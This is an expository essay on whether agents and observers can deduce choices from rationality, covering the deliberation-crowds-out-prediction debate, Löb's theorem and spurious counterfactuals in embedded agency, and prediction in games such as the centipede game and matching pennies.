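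The general claim that most traits are optimal needs a different kind of test. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, attribute the usual confidence in this claim to the idea that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle to an important trait. One successful model cannot establish the general claim, because biologists may have picked a trait that was likely to fit. They would have to examine many traits and count how often selection alone accounts for what they find. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues that biologists can use optimality models without accepting the general claim. *The fall and rise of Dr Pangloss* adds that biologists can now measure many of the genetic and developmental constraints and include them in their theories.

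### What the theologians could not measure

Fermat could describe every option with a single number, the point where a ray enters the water, and Parker could do the same with the length of a mating. Both could also calculate how well each option did. Nobody has a comparable way to list the worlds God could have made, or to calculate how fitting each way of treating Mary would have been.

There was also no way to check the theological arguments' conclusions. Nobody can observe whether Mary was conceived without original sin, so a wrong judgement about what was most fitting would never come to light. Leibniz worked out which world was best from the one God had made, which is like calculating how long a dung fly should mate by timing dung flies. Sober rules this out by requiring independent evidence for auxiliary assumptions, a requirement Parker's experiments met.

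Leibniz's optics came closer to a testable theology, because he named a quantity and derived angles from it. But an atheist could derive the same angles from the same quantity, so correct predictions were no evidence that God had chosen that quantity.

### When selection and learning come close to the best

Biologists know something about how evolution produces good strategies, so they don't have to take it on trust that it does. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, reviews the processes that lead people, animals and firms to behave well, and when each process fails. Natural selection can produce adaptive traits if individuals differ, pass their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences.

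Selection consistently increases a fixed quantity only when the population's effect on its own environment takes an especially simple form. A tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection can favour height until all the trees are tall and none gets more light than before. Every tree would be better off if they had all stayed short. A biologist predicting their height would do better to look for a height at which no single tree could gain by being different, given the height of the others, than to assume that selection maximises the growth of the forest, which would predict short trees.

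Another problem arises when an animal pursues something that only tends to accompany success. A taste for sugar leads an animal to good food where sweet things are scarce and nourishing, but where they are plentiful, an animal that is very good at getting sugar may harm its health. An observer who knew only that evolution had shaped the animal's tastes might wrongly infer that it was aiming at health rather than sugar.

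Learning works best in what psychologists call kind environments, where feedback is prompt, complete and accurate, rather than in wicked ones, where it is late, misleading or missing. Bhui and colleagues report that people make fewer errors of judgement when they can practise and see the results than when someone describes a problem to them once. No method of learning is best everywhere, because any assumption a learner relies on will be misleading in some environment. Thinking harder doesn't fully solve this, since the agent must also decide how much to think, and then how much to think about that decision.

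A learner's earlier choices can also deprive her of feedback. Suppose a new restaurant serves a good meal on eight nights out of ten, and a diner's usual restaurant does so on six. She tries the new one once and never goes back if the meal is bad. Out of many such diners, one in five will return to the worse restaurant for good and never discover their mistake. An observer who knew only how good the restaurants were would expect every diner to end up at the better one. To predict where a particular diner will eat, the observer also needs to know whether her first meal at the new restaurant was good.

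## Can an agent deduce its own choice from its own rationality?

An observer can reason from what is best to what an agent will choose, and so can the agent itself. Suppose Ana can travel by train or by bus, and argues as follows:

1. I always choose the best option.
2. The train is the best option.
3. Therefore I will take the train.

If an agent knows both premises before she chooses, she seems to know her choice before she makes it, and then she has nothing left to decide.

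If she learned that the train is best by comparing it with the bus, that comparison was her deliberation, and she knows what she will do because she has made up her mind. This resolves part of the puzzle, but a problem remains if she can know her choice in some other way. Suppose she has always taken the bus on Fridays and concludes that she will take it today. Since she always chooses the best option, she can infer that the bus is best without comparing it with the train. If this persuades her to take the bus, her prediction comes true even if the train was better.

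### Deliberation and prediction

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not predict its own choice while it is deciding. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The predictions in dispute are act credences, the probabilities an agent gives to taking each action it is still considering. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent never gives any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

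Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks that even the weak thesis claims slightly too much, because an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but sequences in which it doesn't are still possible. He requires only that the agent regard each of its options as a serious possibility. He also lets agents predict other people's choices and their own later choices.

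Even the weak thesis would be a problem for game theorists, who often assume common knowledge of rationality: every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. Each player then knows that she is rational. If she can work out which of her options are irrational, she is certain that she will not choose them, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz thinks that game theorists can usually manage with players who believe in one another's rationality but have no beliefs about their own.

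### Betting on your own choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the usual way of measuring probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains, and somebody is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, so we say she gives rain a probability of 0.45.

Spohn argues that this method fails when people bet on their own choices. Suppose Ana values the bus at 4 units less than the train. Somebody offers her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she takes the bus. The gain of 5 outweighs the worse journey, so she should buy the ticket and take the bus. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same betting rate, but she would gain only 2, so she should refuse it. Her decision depends on the gain rather than the rate, so no betting rate can measure how likely she thinks she is to take the bus.

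Levi uses bets to reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose somebody offers Ana a ticket that pays 100 if she takes the train, which she prefers anyway. She can pay any price up to 100 without losing money, because she can make sure of winning. Her betting rate for the train is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take it. By the weak thesis, the bus is then no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out anything an agent was able to do. Levi finds this unacceptable and concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their current options.

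Rabinowicz objects that Ana may be willing to buy the ticket and take the train without being willing to buy the ticket by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he doubts he will change lanes. If Ana has the slightest doubt that she will take the train, a ticket that costs 100 and pays 100 can only lose her money. Levi answers that she chooses the ticket and the train together, and that if she doubts she would take the train after choosing to, taking it is not an option for her.

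Rabinowicz eventually grants that nobody has a betting rate for a current option, because the offer of a bet changes how likely the agent is to choose that option. But he concludes that betting rates do not always measure probabilities, and he suggests another way to connect them. The agent agrees to trade a betting ticket at a set price without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose Ana is 70% confident that she will take the train, and the ticket pays 100 if she does. At a price of 60, she would expect to gain 10 as the buyer but lose 10 as the seller. She expects to break even on both sides only at 70, so if she guards against the worse case, she will accept no other price. As long as she has no idea which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no extra motive to take the train. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant, and that the smallest hint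 about which side she will be on would give her such a motive.

Whether this rescues act credences depends on what a credence is. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting approach in 1926, defined degrees of belief by the choices people make among bets. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) compares those choices to a row of switches. The settings a person chooses reveal her beliefs about other things, but a bet on whether she will flip a switch only adds a prize for flipping it. Act credences therefore make no sense within Ramsey's theory. The decision theorist Jim Joyce thinks they exist anyway, and that the failure of bets shows only that they are hard to measure.

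### What act credences could be for

Spohn also argues, more simply, that a person chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so she has no use for its probability. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks a person's credences about her own acts help explain how she comes to a decision. In his model, Ana becomes more confident that she will choose the train as she finds it more attractive, and she has decided once she is certain. Because this belief is self-fulfilling, her evidence for it grows as her confidence does, so it isn't wishful thinking.

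Rabinowicz suggests a more practical use. Someone who is very unlikely to choose an option can save time by not examining it closely. But if she is unlikely to choose it only out of habit, she may never discover that it was better, like the diner who never returns to the better restaurant.

He also mentions a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which act credences affect what looks best. A man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death is already waiting in one of them, having predicted where the man will go, and let us say that such predictions are 90% accurate. If the man gives probability p to going to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is

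0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

which is above one half whenever p is. Suppose he treats Death's whereabouts as already settled. As soon as he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, and as soon as he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo does. He can't deduce his choice from his own rationality, because if he concluded that he would go to Aleppo, he would have a reason to go to Damascus instead.

### Seeing through the question

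Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis partly because it leaves gaps in an agent's credences. He argues that agents should change their credences only in response to evidence, but on the strong thesis, credences about an option vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends. A gap in one credence also creates gaps in others. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will be worried. He also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate what he will do when he, with better evidence, could not. Liu and Price (2019) quote his objections at length in *Heart of DARCness*.

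Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common. They imagine a detective who was 75% confident that the butler did it, but learned something new at lunch and is now thinking it over. Calling her 75% confident would now be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at a new figure. Someone making a decision is likewise partway through changing her mind.

They think deliberation also excludes prediction for a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather rather than her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she sees through the question about her belief to the question about rain. Similarly, if you ask someone what she is about to do, she considers what she has reason to do.

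In an example from Liu and Price, the landlady of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the question about tomorrow with a prediction. But if both questions are about this morning, she has asked the same thing twice. He learns what he will do by deciding, and while he is deciding, he can't also treat his order as something to discover from evidence about himself.

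Liu and Price admit that a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order from his past behaviour. Anyone who counts the guest and his phone as a single agent will say that this agent has an act credence. They think much of the dispute is similarly about words. Joyce himself holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and they consider this Levi's thesis in different terms.

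Ordering toast is easy, but evidence about ourselves is harder to ignore when we are deciding to do something difficult. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the thesis because he considered only easy choices. She borrows Berislav Marušić's case of someone who has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. Believing that she will succeed goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

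Vavova compares a runner who has a 30% chance of keeping her resolution with one who never gives up but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but only the first runner's success is up to her. Vavova thinks somebody who treats her own perseverance like a lottery makes a mistake and may cause her own failure. She does not want people to ignore the evidence either, since a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try it in a stressful week without support. She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out.

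She leaves open how it does so. One of her suggestions is that the runner may be more than 30% confident of success because success is up to the runner. But the runner's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them, so this alone is no reason to expect better. Her record is more useful for choosing a plan. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 10 to her, giving up is worth −2, and a short race she is certain to finish is worth 3. With a 30% chance of persevering, the marathon has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so she should choose the short race. If training with a friend would raise the chance to 60%, the marathon would be worth 5.2 and she should choose it instead. Levi allows these predictions because they are about choices she will make later. To find out what is best today, she has to predict those later choices, which may not be the best ones.

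### An agent that knows everything

An omniscient agent would know all its future choices in advance. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that such an agent could not be perfectly rational. He is attacking theories like Michael Smith's, on which you have most reason to do whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of yourself would do or advise. After some refinements, his argument runs:

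1. If an agent is certain of what it will do, and did not become certain by deliberating, then it cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything it will do, and has grounds for this other than deliberation.
4. Therefore no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Premise 1 makes an exception for people like Ana, who know what they will do because they have worked out what to do. Baker has in mind an agent that knows its brain state and the laws of nature, and can calculate its choice from them. Critics object that knowing an action will happen does not make it inevitable. Baker replies that this agent cannot give up its certainty at will, and cannot coherently decide on one action while certain that it will perform another. It therefore cannot decide on anything except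 what it already knows it will do.

One could deny premise 2 by saying that a perfect agent would act well without having to deliberate. Baker thinks Smith can't say this, because on one of Smith's accounts, desires are rational if they would survive well-informed self-criticism, which is a kind of deliberation.

Baker then considers several ways to save the ideal agent. One is for the agent to ignore what it knows about its own choice, as a teacher marking essays ignores what she knows about her students' taste in music. But the teacher ignores their taste because it is irrelevant to their marks. Smith cannot say in advance which facts are irrelevant, because his theory defines good reasons by what the ideal agent would choose.

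The ideal agent might instead be an adviser who knows everything about you but nothing about her own future choices. But she is an idealised version of you, and sometimes she would need to know what you would do if you were ideal. Baker imagines an invasion by demons whom you can defeat only by drinking a potion that makes you ideal. To advise you whether to drink it, she must know whether you would then fight the demons or join them, which amounts to knowing what she herself would do.

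If the agent makes all its plans before it becomes omniscient, it makes them in ignorance. If the future is open, so that there is no fact yet about what the agent will do, it might be able to deliberate, but people in a world with a fixed future would then have either no reasons for action or reasons of a different kind. Smith might also accept that the ideal agent is impossible and still ask what it would advise. Baker does not see why we should obey a being whose standards of rationality differ from ours.

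Finally, Smith could settle for an agent that is almost perfect. It might not know its own future actions, be unable to control its motives by deliberating, or deliberate despite what it knows. Baker points out that these three agents might give conflicting advice, and he doubts that we can say which is closest to perfect. But he admits that lowering the standard may be the best way to develop the theory.

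Baker notes that Tomis Kapitan had earlier used a similar argument against the existence of an omniscient and omnipotent God. Premise 3 is plausible for an agent whose choices follow from laws of nature it did not make. But a theologian can reply, as Smith cannot, that if God made the laws, they depend on his decision, and he may know what he does only by deciding to do it.

### A subject who defies every prediction

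Baker's argument is about what an agent can know of its own choice, and does not settle what others can predict. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a case in which a prediction fails because the agent sees it. A machine can predict with 99% accuracy what people will do next. It is just as accurate about Bob, a rebel, as long as he does not see its prediction. If he sees a prediction that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he does not do it, and if the figure is lower, he does it.

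Three assumptions conflict here: that the machine always predicts correctly, that Bob always defies the prediction he sees, and that somebody can show him the prediction. Askell compares this with the halting problem in computer science, where a similar argument proves that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. She is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict an agent like Bob, even with full information. She says this should not worry us much, because the prediction helps to cause the choice it is about.

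If Bob enjoys defying predictions, defiance is his best option, so he can defeat the machine without choosing at random or acting against his own interests. An observer who knows about this preference can predict him perfectly by keeping the prediction secret, but publishing it changes which option is best. Bob also needs his response to switch abruptly at 50%. If he took the predicted action with probability 1 − p after seeing a prediction of p, the machine could show him 50% and be right.

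Bob could also try to defy his own predictions, but then either his final prediction would be wrong or he would fail to defy it. Askell thinks it plausible that Bob would fail, if he can't help knowing what he will do once he has formed an intention. He has no such difficulty defying other people's predictions. Even if Levi is right that deliberating agents cannot predict themselves, other people may still be able to predict them.

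### Five dollars or ten

So far the agents have been people, or idealised versions of people, and it has been unclear how they reason about themselves. We can follow every step of the reasoning when the agent is a computer program that acts on mathematical proofs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The program knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the amount the program takes.

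The program looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If its search time runs out first, it takes the 10. If the search lasts long enough, the program always takes the 5, even though taking the 5 is plainly worse.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", then it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own reliability about every sentence, which is surprising because we might expect a reliable system to be able to do so. For example, if a system could prove that "0 = 1" is true if it has a proof, it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot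 prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Logicians can construct such a sentence in any system that can describe its own proofs. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. L and the fact that L has a proof together imply P, so P has a proof too. By assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, P is true, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove L, and therefore P.

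Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program's search would reach.
2. The program then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the 5.
3. The world pays it 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program does not take the 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
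5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the program and the world, so the program's proof system can prove step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
8. If the search is long enough, the program finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program takes the 5 because it has proved that it would get nothing for taking the 10, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5. The proof contains no mistake, and S is true, but only in the way that "if Paris is in Japan, then Paris is on the moon" is true. Such a sentence is useless for comparing options. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Ramsey held that "if I do p, q will result" can mean simply that either I do not do p or q is true. The program goes wrong because it interprets its own conditionals this way.

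Searching for longer doesn't help, since a program that stopped earlier would have taken the 10. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the 10 and so never observes the payoff. Ana made a similar mistake when she inferred from her habit of taking the bus that the bus was best.

The result depends partly on a quirk of the program, which takes the 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and otherwise takes the 10. Another program might take whichever option comes out better in the first proof it finds about both. If it checked the shortest proofs first, it would probably take the 10 in this simple world, because it can read each option's payoff directly from the world's code. In a more complicated world, the spurious proof may be shorter, because it doesn't require calculating the rejected option's payoff.

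Agents that use probabilities face a related problem. The probability of B given A is usually defined as P(A and B)/P(A). If an agent is certain that it will not take the 10, the probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have conditional probabilities that are not defined by this ratio. The agent could then have an expectation about taking the 10, but nothing guarantees that the expectation is sensible. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "spurious counterfactuals" for any method of evaluating untaken actions that wrongly makes one look bad.

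### Keeping an agent from proving its own choice

One repair gives the program a rule like Bob's. Before comparing its options, the program looks for a proof that it will not take one of them, and takes that option if it finds one. If its proof system is consistent, it will never find such a proof, because acting on the proof would make its conclusion false. This rule blocks the argument at step 2. To prove that the program takes the 5, the proof system would first have to prove that the new rule does not apply. That requires ruling out a contradiction in its own proofs, which a consistent system cannot do in general.

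The rule is dangerous if the program starts from a false assumption about the world. The program might then prove that it will not drive off a cliff, and the rule would make it drive off. The rule can also mislead a program whose assumptions are all true, as the Troll Bridge puzzle shows. The program gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if a troll destroys the bridge. The troll destroys the bridge if the program crosses because of the rule, and otherwise does nothing. Let Q be "if the program crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that the program stays put if it finds a proof of Q, unless the rule makes it cross. If Q has a proof, only the rule could make the program cross, and the troll would then destroy the bridge. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. The program can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove Q, and it stays put. Yet if its proof system is consistent,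 the rule never applies, so the troll would have let it cross safely.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally choose at random. Every option then has a probability above zero, so the conditional probabilities are defined. The agent will also eventually take the 10 and see that it is worth 10. But it must not know when it is about to choose at random. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a separate case and keep its spurious beliefs about all the others.

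Choosing at random can be dangerous, since one of the options may be to walk off a cliff. It can also mislead the agent when others respond to how it chooses. Suppose a lender can read borrowers' code and lends only to programs that never default on purpose. A program that normally repays, but defaults at random once in a thousand loans, keeps the money each time it defaults and still gets its next loan, so it may conclude that defaulting is profitable. But if it began to default on purpose, the lender would see this in its code and stop lending to it.

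The remaining approach is to find a better account of what would happen if the agent did something else. In the $5 and $10 case, we can replace the agent's choice in the world's code with "10" and see that the world pays $10, without asking whether the agent would ever choose it. This works because the world depends on the choice in only one place. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the world may also contain copies of the agent. Suppose two copies of a program can each keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other. If we change one copy's choice and hold the other's fixed, keeping the dollar is always better by $1. If we change both choices together, each copy gets $3 when both give and only $1 when both keep. We therefore need a rule for which parts of the world change along with the agent's choice before we can say which option is best.

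Philosophers often explain "if this had happened" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which it did happen. But logic determines what a program without randomness does, so no possible world contains the same program doing something else with the same inputs. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent must sometimes reason about logical impossibilities, which rules out most existing accounts. They listed this as an open problem in 2019, and as of 2025 no solution was generally accepted.

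## Can rational players predict one another's moves?

Agents often have to predict what others will do before choosing. Economists call a situation a game when each agent's best option depends on what the others do. The states of the world that an agent is unsure about then include the other players' choices, and those players are trying to predict its choice at the same time.

### Removing dominated strategies

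Suppose Rosa chooses a row of this table and Carl chooses a column, at the same time. Both know the table, which lists Rosa's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |

Common knowledge of rationality is enough to predict both moves:

1. Whichever row Rosa picks, Carl gets more from Centre than from Right. If he is rational, he does not play Right.
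2. If Rosa knows that Carl is rational, she can ignore the right-hand column. In the other two columns, Top always pays her more than Bottom, so she plays Top.
3. If Carl knows that Rosa is rational, and knows that she knows he is, he expects Top. He therefore plays Centre, which pays him 3, rather than Left, which pays him 1.

None of these steps requires an act credence, because each player reasons only about the other's choice. But each step requires one more level of knowledge about what the players know. An observer who knows just that both players are rational can rule out only Right.

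The prediction can hold even if Rosa has some doubt about what Carl will do. Top pays her 2 more than Bottom if Carl plays Left or Centre, and 5 less if he plays Right. She should therefore play Top as long as she gives Right a probability below 2/7, or about 29%.

In other games, the same method rules out no moves. Suppose Rosa and Carl have agreed to have lunch together but forgot to say whether to meet at the station or the museum, and each cares only about finding the other. Rosa should go to the station if she thinks Carl will probably go there. He might well go there if he thinks she will, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to the museum, so they could miss each other even if their rationality is common knowledge.

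It would not help much if they both preferred the station. Suppose lunch together there is worth 10 to each of them and lunch together at the museum is worth 1. The museum is still Rosa's best choice if she is more than 10/11 sure that Carl will be there. Friends do usually meet, perhaps because they have met at the station before, but their past habits do not follow from their rationality.

### Rationalisable strategies and Nash equilibrium

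In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which strategies are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. A strategy is a player's complete plan for a game, which in these two examples is a single move. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' strategies that gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of this kind, and so on without end.

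In a two-player game, the rationalisable strategies are exactly those that remain after we repeatedly remove any strategy dominated by another strategy or by a random mixture of others. Only Top and Centre are rationalisable in the table, but both places are rationalisable in the lunch game.

Game theorists usually predict something narrower called a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. In the lunch game, both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the museum. But if Rosa goes to the station because she expects Carl there, and Carl goes to the museum because he expects her there, each has chosen rationally but the result is not an equilibrium.

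In the early 1980s, the statistician Joseph Kadane and the political scientist Patrick Larkey argued that a player should maximise expected utility given the probabilities of the others' moves, but that no principle of rationality determines how to arrive at those probabilities (reported in Levi 1998, *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*). Whether the other players are rational, and what they want and believe, are empirical questions. Players should answer them with whatever evidence they have, and nothing guarantees that their answers will be consistent with one another.

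Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two players' expectations form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. Suppose, in the version of the lunch game where both places are equally good, that Rosa knows Carl is 80% sure she will go to the station. She can work out that he will go there, so she must be certain of it. But if Carl knows that she is certain, he can work out that she will go to the station too, so he cannot still be only 80% sure. Rosa and Carl can know each other's expectations only if each is certain the other will go to the station, each is certain the other will go to the museum, or each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either.

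With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's result also requires the players' expectations to be common knowledge and the players to share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, in their survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, doubt the common prior, among other assumptions, and are dissatisfied with this justification of Nash equilibrium. Even for two players, the theorem assumes much of what a prediction was supposed to provide, since Rosa hardly needs it to predict where Carl will go if she already knows what he expects.

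### Reasoning back from the last move

When players move in turn and can see each other's moves, they can reason backwards from the end of the game. The economist Robert Rosenthal described the best-known example in 1981, now called the centipede game. Rosa and Carl take turns, starting with Rosa, and at each turn the player can end the game or stay in. With four turns, and the payoffs that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses, the game can end in five ways:

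| How the game ends | Rosa gets | Carl gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa ends it at turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl ends it at turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rosa ends it at turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carl ends it at turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody ends it | 6 | 5 |

At turn 4, Carl would end the game to get 6 rather than 5. Rosa can foresee this at turn 3, so she would end the game there and get 4 rather than 3. Carl can foresee that at turn 2, so he would end the game there and get 4 rather than 3. At turn 1, Rosa therefore expects only 1 if she stays in, so she ends the game and gets 2. This method, called backward induction, predicts that Rosa will get 2 and Carl will get 1, although they could have had 6 and 5 if both had stayed in throughout.

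The argument depends on what Carl would do at turn 2, but it also implies that a rational Rosa never lets him reach that turn. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) lists several things he might think if she does. He might doubt that Rosa is rational, that she believes he is rational, or that she believes he believes she is rational.

His best move depends on his answer. If he thinks Rosa will stay in again at turn 3 with probability r, then staying in at turn 2 and ending the game at turn 4 gives him an expected 6r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 3r. If r is above one third, this is more than the 4 he can take now. Similarly, if Rosa thinks at turn 1 that there is more than one chance in three that Carl will stay in, she does better by staying in and ending the game at turn 3. She might then have a good reason to make a move that backward induction rules out for rational players.

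### Aumann and Stalnaker on surprises

Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of this kind, play follows the backward-induction path. His model has a set of possible states, each of which fixes every player's strategy. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, a player knows which of several groups of states contains the actual state, but not which state in that group it is. What a player knows is therefore always true.

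The 1995 proof assumes that players would choose rationally at every turn, including turns they know nobody will reach. Critics objected, and in 1998 Aumann showed that this assumption is unnecessary for the centipede game. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge, at the start, that they will choose rationally at the turns they reach.

To see why, suppose turn 3 were the latest turn that play could reach on this assumption. Carl would then know at turn 2 that if he stayed in, Rosa would end the game at the next turn and leave him with 3. He could have taken 4, so staying in would be irrational at a turn he actually reached. Turn 3 therefore cannot be the latest. The same reasoning excludes turns 4 and 2, so Rosa must end the game at turn 1. The proof does not depend on what the players would do after a move that nobody makes. Aumann notes that in some other games, rationality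 at the turns the players reach is not enough.

An observer who is sure that the players' rationality is common knowledge can use the theorem to predict what Rosa will do. Carl can't use it to work out what to think if she stays in, because the theorem covers only cases where she doesn't.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats this advice as part of the problem. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), he argues that whether a choice is rational depends both on what players believe and on how they would revise their beliefs if something surprised them. He is therefore concerned with what Carl would believe, perhaps falsely, about Rosa's next move if Carl found himself at turn 2.

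Suppose Carl starts out certain that Rosa will end the game, but if she surprised him by staying in, he would conclude that she always stays in. He would then stay in at turn 2. If Rosa knows this about him, she stays in at turn 1, ends the game at turn 3 and gets 4. Carl gets 3, when he could have had 4 by ending the game at turn 2. Both did what was best given their beliefs, and both may have started out believing in each other's rationality, in each other's belief in it, and so on. But Carl was wrong about what Rosa expected him to do. Aumann's theorem excludes this case because it requires knowledge, and he warns that being certain of something false does not count as knowing it.

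Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difference between knowledge and belief. The economist Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players need not keep following backward induction after someone departs from it, a claim he later described as generally accepted. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), he eventually conceded that Aumann's claim can be justified under a suitable reinterpretation of "knowledge".

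Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, show that the method requires each player to know that the players are rational at later turns, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. So backward induction would still work at turn 2 if Carl thought that Rosa had stayed in by accident, for example by pressing the wrong button, and would not do it again.

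It would also work if he looked for a sensible purpose behind her move. She might have stayed in because she expected him to do the same and planned to end the game at turn 3, in which case he should end it at turn 2. He has a reason to stay in only if he takes her move as a sign that she will stay in again. Which explanation is most likely depends on what people are like, and assuming that everyone chooses the best option cannot settle it.

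### Learning a rule that the opponent abandons

Players who meet repeatedly can learn about each other from experience. Suppose Rosa and Carl play matching pennies once a day. Each lays a coin heads or tails up without seeing the other's. Rosa wins a dollar from Carl if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. If each cares only about money, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose heads with probability one half. Neither can then predict which side the other will choose, but each can predict the probabilities correctly. Choosing at random like this is called a mixed strategy.

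In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which rational players who revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem learn to predict each other. Each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players are actually using. Suppose Rosa starts out 99% sure that Carl tosses a fair coin every day, and gives the remaining 1% to his alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails. If he does alternate, then after ten days the results are 1,024 times as probable under alternation as under a fair coin, and Rosa is about 91% sure that he alternates.

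But Rosa will then match Carl's coin every day, and if he is rational and notices this, he will stop alternating. The economist John Nachbar argued that this difficulty is widespread. The players' initial beliefs have to allow for the strategies that rational players with those beliefs would follow, and it is hard to find plausible beliefs that do.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates his criticism with players who care only about the current round's result and do not know each other's payoffs exactly. Each assumes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and estimates it from past play. Given almost any estimate, either heads or tails has the higher expected payoff, so a rational player chooses it for certain. As the estimates change, the player switches between the two. Neither player ever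 behaves as the other assumes, so their forecasts remain wrong however long they play.

### Prizes of privately known value

Nachbar's criticism leaves open whether players could succeed with different beliefs, or without using Bayes' theorem at all. Foster and Young prove that in some games no method of learning works. In their main example, the players win prizes instead of dollars:

| | Carl plays heads | Carl plays tails |
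|---|---|---|
| Rosa plays heads | Carl buys Rosa an ice cream | Rosa buys Carl a cola |
| Rosa plays tails | Rosa buys Carl a bag of chips | Carl buys Rosa a milkshake |

Rosa's and Carl's tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose again that they think only about today. Carl alternated between tails and heads in the first ten rounds, starting with tails, so Rosa may expect tails next and play tails herself. If Carl predicts her well, he expects this and plays heads, which makes her prediction wrong.

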